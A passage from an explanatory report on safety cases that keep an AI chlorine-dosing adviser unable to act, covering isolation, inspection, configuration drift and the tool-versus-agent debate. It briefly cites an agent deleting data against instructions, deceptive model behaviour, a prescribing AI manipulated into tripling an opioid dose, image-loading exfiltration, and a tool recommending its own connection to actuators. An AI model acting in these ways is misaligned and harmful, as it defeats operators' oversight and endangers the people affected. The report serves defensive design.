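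> No output of the adviser changes the chlorine dose except through an operator's deliberate act.

"No output" includes anything a fault or an intruder might make the adviser produce. A "deliberate act" means an authorised operator decides on a dose and types it under her own login. Pressing a confirm button or clicking a link would not count. The claim covers only the dose, so the works writes similar claims for orders to suppliers and for the interlock's limit.

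| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory: the works has listed every reader of the output and every actuator in scope | Four lists that agree; two searches of the site, one from the adviser and one from the pump; the search for the test dose of 4.9 | A forgotten program, modem or actuator |
| Connector: no software interface carries the output to an actuator | Inspection of the installed software; a plain-text screen; a separate program that passes only numbers from 0.0 to 5.0 and prepared reasons | A supplier's update that adds a tool; a screen that loads images |
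| Route: nothing leads out of the island except to an operator | Photographs of the gateway with the transmitter on the plant's side; inspection of every cable, port and radio | A new modem; storage media that leave the island |
| Credential: the adviser cannot obtain anything that the controller accepts | The controller's list of accounts; a search of the server for keys and passwords | A password in a log file; an account that several people share |
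| Persistence: the other absences still hold today | Records of changes; seals on the cabinets; the date of the last inspection | A change that nobody recorded |
| Operator: the risk from operators who follow wrong advice is tolerable | Operators' responses to planted errors; the adviser's record; tests of the interlock | Sensor drift; harmful doses below the interlock's limit |

The route claim and a complete inventory together establish the top claim, whatever connectors and credentials the adviser has. The connector and credential claims are a backup in case the route claim is wrong. The persistence claim extends the result from the day of the inspection to the present.

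The works needs the operator claim to show that the adviser is acceptably safe, because an operator's deliberate act can still be a mistake. That conclusion is broader than the top claim, which the operator claim does not support. Bloomfield and Rushby generally expect sub-claims to guarantee the claim above them, so a careful author would place the top claim and the operator claim side by side under the broader conclusion.

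The works asks an engineer from another plant to look for defeaters. She asks what happens to the red memory stick that brings updates to the adviser's server. After each update, somebody takes it back to an office computer to load the next one. The works had considered the stick harmless because it never entered the plant's side. But a program on the adviser's server could write a file to the stick, and the office computer could open it. This is a route out of the island, so the route claim is false.

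The works replaces the stick with write-once discs. It fits the server with a read-only disc drive, seals the other ports, and shreds each disc after use. The defeater stays in the safety case along with this answer.

For the operator claim, the works uses its earlier estimate of 0.05 harmful doses a year, or one in 20 years. This estimate leaves out harmful doses too low to trigger the interlock. The engineers cannot decide alone whether this risk is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby treat tolerability as a social and political question about who bears a risk and who benefits from it. Here the people who drink the water bear most of the risk, while the works benefits by using less chlorine.

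### How to support a negative

A proof covers every case at once. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core is designed to contain too little fissile material, which sustains the chain reaction. They consider this argument much stronger than a calculation that a core with plenty of fissile material would be very unlikely to explode. The argument from a missing cable has the same form, as does Kletz's principle that what you don't have can't leak.

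However, a proof about the works' network covers only the network in the model. Lee and colleagues describe a similar deduction, that a system without external network access cannot leak data, and point out that such reasoning requires stable premises. The works therefore lists its premises separately: that the configuration files match the equipment, that the gateway points the right way, and that nobody has added a radio. Each premise needs its own evidence, which the proof cannot supply.

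**Testing** limits how likely success can be but does not exclude it. Suppose a tester makes n attempts to change the dose from the adviser's server, and all of them fail. As with the month of traffic recordings, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

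The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. After 300 failed attempts, the upper bound is about 1 per cent. To reduce it to one in a million, the tester would need about three million failed attempts, and no number of attempts would reduce it to zero.

The attempts also have to be independent and representative. A firewall rule that blocks one connection will block 299 identical ones, so 300 such attempts show no more than one does. Intruders also don't pick attempts at random, but look for one that works. The bound is therefore of little use for the route claim. It is more useful for the interlock, because excessive doses are not chosen to defeat it. To support its assumption that the interlock misses only 1 excessive dose in 100, the works would need about 300 tests in varied conditions with no misses.

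A reviewer can compare different kinds of evidence by working out how much each should change her mind. Bloomfield and Rushby use measures from confirmation theory for this. One of them is the logarithm of the ratio

> P(E | C) / P(E | not C),

where C is the claim and E the evidence. The ratio is high if the evidence would be much more likely with a true claim than with a false one.

Suppose the reviewer is 90 per cent sure that no hidden modem connects the adviser's server to the outside. If there is one, each random connection attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Three hundred attempts are certain to fail without a modem and have a 74 per cent chance of all failing with one. That result is therefore only 1.35 times as likely without a modem as with one, and it raises her confidence only to about 92 per cent. If an inspector who would spot a modem 95 times out of 100 opens the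 cabinet instead, finding none is 20 times as likely without a modem as with one, which raises her confidence to more than 99 per cent.

Inspection is this informative only if the inspector has a complete list of places to look. Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many connections both missed. Suppose one inspector starts at the adviser's server, another starts at the pump, and both work through the whole site. The first lists 12 connections and the second lists 10, with 8 on both lists. The second inspector therefore found two-thirds of the connections on the first one's list. If she also found two-thirds of all the connections, there are 15 in total. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is missing.

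Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimated number of connections will be too low if some are hard for anybody to find, such as a modem inside a sealed pump housing. Those are the connections most likely to have escaped every earlier check.

### Whether three absences multiply

Multiplying the probabilities that the connector, route and credential claims are false assumes that the errors are independent. If each claim still has a 0.01 probability of being false after all the checks, then under that assumption the probability that all three are false is 0.01³, or one in a million.

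Now suppose that a tenth of the errors come from a shared cause that makes all three claims false at once. The probability becomes

> 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of this, so further work on the separate errors would achieve almost nothing.

At a small water works, errors may share a cause because one administrator installs the software, configures the network and manages the accounts. If she sets up remote maintenance for a supplier, she may create a connector, a route and a credential as part of the same job. An incomplete inventory can also be a shared cause, because nobody checks the programs, cables or accounts of a machine that isn't on the list. The figure of a tenth is only an illustration. If half of the errors had a shared cause, the result would be about one in 200.

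Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar warning about backup systems. Adding a second system of a different design usually improves reliability, but engineers find it very hard to establish how much, and they cannot assume the two will fail independently.

Multiplication also fails when a path does not require all three errors. The stock program sent its orders through its own mail account. The adviser had no credential for that account and didn't need one, so the credential claim was true but offered no protection.

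The works can reduce the shared causes by having different people check the three claims, using different records. The administrator should not sign off her own accounts. Even then, the works has no good basis for claiming one in a million.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confident its assessors can be in that judgement. These probabilities concern the assessors' confidence, not the accident rate. The 0.01 is the chance that the works is mistaken about its own plant. Even if all three claims are false, nothing happens until a fault or an intruder uses the path.

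### Why nuclear regulators look to the architecture

Nuclear regulators have a further reason to rely on a system's architecture, meaning the arrangement of the AI and the equipment around it. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. This makes it hard to trust the component with any safety function, so the assurance may have to come from the architecture.

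The regulators argue that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot provide any significant assurance of safety. They suggest isolating the AI and using conventional equipment to limit its inputs and outputs. If every output that can get through is safe, an unexpected failure of the AI may have no harmful consequences. The paper sets out principles and imposes no requirements.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, supports the same approach. It concludes that gaining sufficient confidence in the AI component itself is "very unlikely to be feasible". Any justification will therefore mainly concern the wider system.

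Adelard gives several reasons. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it, but an AI component's behaviour depends largely on its training data. Correcting one error means changing the data or the model, which can alter the response to every other input. The component's output can also change abruptly between similar inputs. If it gives good advice at two levels of cloudiness, an engineer cannot assume it will do so at a level in between.

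This reasoning helps with the top claim at the water works, which holds even if everything the adviser produces is wrong. It does not help with the operator claim, which relies on the estimate that 1 in 100 recommendations is wrong. The works can count past errors, but that count may not apply after a flood or a change of sensor.

The works still needs evidence about the quality of the advice, even though the adviser cannot act. If the works assumed that every recommendation was wrong and kept its other figures, it would expect five harmful doses a year instead of one in 20 years. That assumption is unrealistic, since operators would soon stop following such an adviser.

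Adelard also sorts AI systems by autonomy. Systems that provide information or advice count as "no action", while those with limited control or full autonomy count as "action". At the advice level, operators have to actively accept any suggested action. A confirm button would meet that description, but it needs a software path from the model to the equipment. A "no action" rating therefore does not establish the top claim, so the works has to rely on its own inspection.

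### How a sound case can mislead

Bloomfield and Rushby see three main ways AI assurance might go wrong. It may address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques for the right ones, or fail to explain its claims to the public. They use aviation to illustrate the first problem. By their account, accidents of modern aircraft have happened because the safety requirements did not deal with some hazard, and none has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met those requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes linked to MCAS, a flight-control function, the hazard was a fault in a single sensor.

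The works could also verify every absence and still overlook the main danger, which is operators following wrong advice. Inspectors can photograph cables and count accounts, but the quality of advice is hard to measure, so most of the safety case will probably be about the absences. On the works' own figures, operators who follow wrong advice cause 0.05 harmful doses a year, while the chance that all three absences have failed is about 0.001. Spending the next budget on a second gateway instead of better sensors would therefore probably reduce the smaller risk. However, an intruder might do far more damage than a mistaken operator, so the absences deserve more attention than this comparison suggests.

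CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe how advice about one part of a nuclear plant can affect safety in another. In their example, an AI system analyses the turbine's maintenance records and identifies work that the plant could skip. With less maintenance, the turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown can trigger a reactor shutdown and put extra demand on the reactor's safety systems. The AI system can have this effect without any connection to the turbine or the reactor.

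A good case can also make the people who write it complacent. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the primary hazards in assurance to be complacency and confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Habli and colleagues write that safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety, a danger that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They also acknowledge criticism that robust evidence is lacking that safety cases work as a way of regulating. Companies and regulators have adopted safety cases mainly because the approach seems sensible.

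One remedy is to have somebody write a *counter-case*, a structured argument, with its own evidence, that a system is not safe enough. Barrett and colleagues wrote three about Google DeepMind's safety case. One challenged the safety case's reliance on human oversight, partly because an AI system can produce more output than people can realistically review.

The works asks the visiting engineer to argue the counter-case that the adviser has made the water less safe, even though it cannot touch the pump. She compares the operators' logbooks from before and after the adviser was installed. Operators used to walk to the river intake at the start of every eight-hour shift, but last week they went only three times. If a farm upstream spilled a chemical that the plant's sensors can't detect, an operator would once have had a chance to notice it within eight hours. Now it might take two days or more.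 The works makes the walks compulsory again and adds the logbook to the evidence for the operator claim.

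## How advice-only systems come to act, and how the absence is kept

The safety case for the chlorine adviser holds as long as nobody connects the adviser to anything, but some of its users will want to. An operator who has typed in hundreds of good recommendations may well ask why the adviser can't enter them itself.

Health workers have similar wishes. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an interview study, a nurse said that automatic coordination of the next steps would spare staff a lot of organisational work, but still wanted to know what the system had done. Advice-only designs rely on these workers' checks, so designers cannot simply dismiss their requests.

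### Google's cooling system

Google moved from advice to direct control of its data-centre cooling within about two years. In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a system that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers. The system used neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to that of its computers. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would stay within operating limits. DeepMind reported that cooling took 40 per cent less energy in a live test.

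At first, managers decided whether to carry out each of the AI's recommendations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Google's own account, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), explains why the company gave the AI control. The operators had learned some useful practices from the system, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

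In the 2018 version, a program in the cloud collects readings every five minutes, chooses the settings that should use the least energy within its safety limits, and sends them back. The local control system checks the settings and applies them. This schedule allows 288 changes a day, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need more than nine and a half hours.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

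- The AI estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards the doubtful ones.
- Two separate checks apply, one in the cloud against limits set by the operators and one in the local control system against its own limits.
- Google monitors the system continuously for violations of its safety limits.
- After a violation, control switches automatically to a neutral state.
- The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
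- The cloud program and the data centre stay in constant communication.
- Conventional control rules stand ready as a backup.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

Google also gave up some savings by confining the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later, and they expected further gains from more data. These figures and the 2016 figure all come from Google, and they do not show that control saved less than advice, because the 2018 figures measure energy per unit of cooling and the 2016 figure measures the total energy spent on cooling.

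The safeguards limit what a bad setting can do, but they do not restore the structural guarantee that the cloud program cannot act, because a path runs from it to the cooling equipment whether or not an operator is present. The constant communication listed among the safeguards is itself a route that an advice-only design would leave out. This may be a reasonable choice for cooling, since the local system can enforce a safe range and another setting follows within five minutes. NAMUR's wish to automate the acceptance of requests under NE 178 follows similar reasoning.

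### Tools and agents

People who study advanced AI were arguing about this choice before Google made it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on making a future, vastly intelligent AI pursue goals that suit human beings. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he objected that the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called a *tool*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car.

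Karnofsky compared two programs, a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. The tool then reports that action to the user, with its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent executes it. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought they usually could, though he was not highly confident that all intelligence works this way. He argued that a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, and that it would have no reason to deceive anyone because it has no goal of its own.

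Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that such developers would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, so they would probably ignore a theory of friendly goals too. He thought the right response was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. He also accepted that a tool might gradually collect data with less human review, once experience had shown that particular steps worked as intended. Google later dropped human review similarly, but for actions on machinery.

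Four years after Karnofsky's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would displace tools because they are more profitable and more intelligent. The economic argument is that the slowest step limits the pace of a process. Suppose a model takes 30 seconds to choose a setting and a person takes 30 seconds to review it. With the reviewer in place, even an instantaneous model could only double the pace. If a better model takes 3 seconds, each decision takes 33, and removing the reviewer makes the process 11 times as fast. The faster the model, the greater the gain from removing the reviewer.

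Gwern also expects reviewers to lose their skills until they introduce more errors than they catch. In chess contests between teams that combined humans and computers, people at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose which data to study, run experiments and decide how long to work on a question. An agent can also refrain from acting, so in principle it can perform as well as any tool. That proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and it does not address safety.

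Many of the actions on Gwern's list do not require an actuator. A model behind a one-way gateway can still select which parts of its input to focus on and how long to compute. A company can also train a model as an agent elsewhere and install a copy as an adviser. Web searches and physical experiments do need a connection, so an advice-only design gives up only part of the advantage Gwern describes.

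A tool may also recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, points out that the AI is one of its owner's most effective resources, so the best plan it can find may be one in which it acts. If the manager of the water works asked the chlorine adviser how to cut costs, it might recommend that he connect it to the pump. If he did, he would be acting deliberately and with authorisation.

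Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025) propose to keep agency out of the model itself. Their "Scientist AI" would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. They would train it on a fixed objective that does not depend on interaction with the world. It could also make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, so that it could not improve its accuracy by steering events. They expect more computing power to make the system safer, because it should bring the system closer to the training objective's single best solution.

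Scientist AI is a research plan. Its safety would depend on whether its training had worked, which an inspector could not establish by checking its connections, though those would matter too. Bengio and colleagues want to use it to speed up research, to help build more capable AI safely, and as a guardrail on agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough. If software applies that threshold, a path runs from the estimate to the agent's actuators, and one bad estimate could allow a harmful action. An AI without goals can therefore still count as acting under the execution test.

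Experience with AI agents supports parts of these positions. Karnofsky was right that execution can be a separate step, as it is in a tool call. Gwern was right about the demand for agents, since tools that directly modify outside systems accounted for most MCP tool usage by February 2026. But agents have not replaced tools everywhere. Operators in Pima County still decide whether to follow the model's chlorine recommendations, and Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the shift to agents.

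Karnofsky's expectation that a tool would have no reason to deceive now looks less plausible. Many advisory systems today are language models trained on human writing, and Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which such models behaved deceptively. The Replit deletion is weaker evidence because, although the agent disobeyed an instruction, nobody has shown that it was pursuing its own goal.

### Connections that nobody decided to make

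Google chose to give its system control. An absence can also end without any such choice, through *configuration drift*, the gradual departure of a system from its approved set-up. The company that owns the water works could suffer it in several ways:

- A supplier adds AI to a product the works already owns. The next version of the control panel's software might include an assistant that can change settings and needs an internet connection. CISA and its partner agencies expect more devices with AI that can modify control.
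- A connector arrives switched on. An update to the advice screen might start loading images, as Microsoft's Copilot did in the EchoLeak case.
- A temporary permission stays in place. A technician might give the adviser's account write access to the controller for one afternoon of tests, then go on holiday.
- Somebody automates a chore. The one-way gateway prevents a script from copying doses into the controller, but at the unstaffed pumping stations the same office computer displays the recommended schedule and uploads the approved one. A script there could copy one into the other.

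The small risks from individual changes add up, even though each change can look harmless to the person who makes it. Suppose the works makes 200 changes a year to its computers and equipment, and each has an independent 1 in 500 chance of opening a path from the adviser to an actuator. The chance of at least one such path opening within the year is 1 − (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent.

### Keeping the approved configuration

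The works therefore lists in advance the changes that void parts of its safety case, so that a technician fitting a new display does not have to judge whether the change matters.

| Change | Claims to establish again |
|---|---|
| New software or a new version on the adviser's server or screen | Inventory, connector, operator |
| New cable, radio, port or device on the adviser's island | Inventory, route |
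| New account or wider permission on the controller | Credential |
| New program or machine that reads the recommendations | Inventory, connector, route |
| New or retrained model | Operator |
| New chlorine sensor or changed interlock limit | Operator |

Retraining the model does not void the top claim, which holds for any output. But the new model may be wrong more often, or in ways that operators find harder to notice. Whenever any claim is void, the operators set the dose without the adviser. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, so the works also switches the adviser off for one week every quarter to keep the operators in practice.

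The agencies recommend keeping an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and a record of a known good state. At the works, this record covers installed files, accounts, permissions, network settings and scheduled jobs. Each file has a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents that almost certainly changes if the contents do. A program compares the current configuration with the approved one every day and reports any difference to an engineer.

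A daily comparison shortens the time a path stays open. At the assumed rate of 0.4 new paths a year, with an inspection every 12 months, the works would have an open path for about two months in an average year. If a daily comparison caught every one, the total would fall to about five hours. It won't catch every one, because a modem plugged into a cabinet may not appear in any file, so the works still needs people to open the cabinets.

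The comparison must not itself create a route out of the isolated network, as it would if the adviser's server sent its results to an office computer. The server displays a single code for its whole configuration, and an operator compares it with a printed card. An intruder who controlled the server could fake the code, so once a month a technician starts the server from a write-once disc and runs the comparison with software the intruder couldn't have altered.

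Permissions expire by default. For example, a supplier's technician gets an account that closes at six in the evening, and he has to ask again if the job takes longer. Forgetting about a permission then causes a nuisance instead of leaving access open.

Contracts help with changes the supplier makes. CISA and its partners advise owners to require explicit details of AI features, a list of software components and information about where the models run. Suppliers should also report any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and operators should control whether AI features are on. Turning a feature off is less secure than using a version without it, because the next update might turn it back on. A supplier may also misunderstand its own product, so the works inspects each new version regardless of the contract.

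Finally, the works repeats its search for the test dose of 4.9 every quarter. It also keeps testing the operators with planted errors and the interlock with excessive doses.

### One change, from request to approval

Suppose the operators want the adviser to use rain forecasts, because heavy rain upstream makes the river cloudy several hours later. The supplier already sells a version that does this by fetching the forecast from the internet.

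The shift supervisor writes down what she wants and why. An engineer compares the request with the list of changes and finds that it would void the inventory, connector, route and operator claims. The old version stays in use while the works examines the new one on a spare machine that isn't connected to the plant.

The supplier discloses a new chat assistant, as the contract required. The bill of materials also lists a mail library that the supplier did not disclose. The library is part of a feature that emails daily summaries and is on by default. The works asks for a version without the assistant, the mail feature or the code that fetches forecasts, and checks the installed package when it arrives.

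The forecast still has to reach the adviser. The engineer proposes a second one-way gateway, with its transmitter on an office computer and its receiver on the island. This gateway carries data only from the office to the island, so it gives the model no way to reach anything new. A false forecast could still lead to bad advice. A small program on the island therefore accepts only 24 numbers, one for each hour's rainfall, and discards everything else.

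The new version runs alongside the old one without showing its recommendations to the operators. They consider about 1,000 recommendations a year, so collecting 300 takes nearly four months. If none of the 300 is wrong, the works can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, provided that those months are typical. A dry spring would provide little evidence of how the new version handles storms, so the engineer also runs it on records of past floods.

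On the day of installation, the supplier's technician gets an account that expires that evening. An inspector who had no part in designing the system photographs both gateways to check that the first has its transmitter on the plant side and the second on the office side, so that both send to the island. She searches the site for new connections, repeats the 4.9 test and finds the number only on the advice screen and in the local log. The operators then receive several planted errors based on false rain forecasts.

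The manager renews the approval after the inspector reports that all the claims hold again. The new configuration becomes the approved one, the printed card gets a new code, and the safety case records who requested the change, who checked it and when the next inspection is due.

### When the power to act is worth granting

These measures protect the works against a connected adviser, but having operators enter the doses introduces other errors. By the works' earlier estimate, operators who follow wrong advice will cause 0.05 harmful doses a year, and direct control would double that figure. The operators therefore prevent about one harmful dose every 20 years. At a rate of one typing error in 1,000 doses, they also mistype about one dose a year. If one in 20 of those errors did harm, they would cancel the benefit.

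This estimate leaves out intruders, who could use a connection to send one harmful dose after another. That risk is a good reason to keep the adviser at the works disconnected. A connection may be justified where an intruder could do little harm and delay does harm every day.

An emergency physician describes such delays in *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Patients run out of essential medication and cannot get refills, and an untreated urinary infection spreads to the kidneys. According to the article, only 1 per cent of heart failure patients receive the recommended drugs, and more than half die within five years. The physician, who recently joined a company that sells such AI, argues that many Americans are choosing between AI and no care at all. The article also reports that researchers manipulated an AI prescribing service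 into tripling an opioid dose.

Some people argue that doctors make the AI's results worse. A viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, predicts that AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctors with AI in cognitive medical tasks. Its writers include an investor and the chief executive of a health-AI company.

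*AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion piece in Hindustan Times, reports that an analysis of 52 studies found clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately. In a Kenyan trial, AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure. So even if an AI gives better answers when working alone, that is not enough to show that patients would benefit if it acted alone.

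The same article describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025. It tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, within limits that a clinician sets, and it can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. No clinician approves each dose, but a person, not the software, administers the insulin. Some of the benefit of delegation may therefore be available without connecting the software to an actuator. Jia and colleagues would instead let an algorithm act alone, but only on suitable cases.

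Liu and Liu propose two documents for systems that do act. An *automation scope of practice* records what the system may do and under which conditions, much as a nurse's or pharmacist's scope of practice does. An *autonomy safety case* links that authority to evidence from the actual deployment and to the remaining risks. If the conditions are not met, the system should withhold the action, drop to a lower level of authority or stop acting. Liu and Liu's examples illustrate the classification but do not show that delegated action is safe.

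*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* explains how a hospital could draw up such a scope. It divides the work into tasks and assigns each to one of four tiers, according to clinical risk, time pressure, how easy the output is to verify and how much the task depends on a physician's judgement. Severe or irreversible harm, conflicting evidence or a risk of unfair treatment calls for more review. The hospital then decides who may act on the output and who must supervise. It may not delegate Tier 0 tasks at all.

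In October 2026, the American Medical Association issued a non-binding framework based on the principle that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through performance. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it covers what the AI does, what shows that it can do it, what it may do under which conditions, and who is responsible. None of these proposals sets a general threshold at which action becomes acceptable. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should increase with autonomy.

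The owner of the water works could try a scope of practice at one unstaffed pumping station, where a technician may take an hour to arrive. The adviser might be allowed to set the dose between 1.4 and 2.2 milligrams per litre and change it by at most 0.2 an hour, but only while two chlorine sensors agreed and their readings were less than ten minutes old. A conventional controller at the station would enforce the limits, and the adviser's credential would not work at any other station or on the interlock.

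The safety case for that station would need a new top claim that no output of the adviser sets a dose outside the permitted range. The works would also have to show that they could tolerate anything the adviser did within the range. A faulty model could follow every rule and still hold the dose at 1.4 when the river needed 2.2, so the station would need a low-chlorine alarm with its own sensor.

If the sensors disagreed, the controller would keep the last dose and call the technician. That dose might soon be wrong, so this is safe only if she can get there in time. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes a similar rule for medicine, that delegated authority should shrink as the capacity to correct errors declines. Under that rule, if snow closed the road to the station, the adviser would lose its authority to change the dose, and an operator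 would set it remotely.
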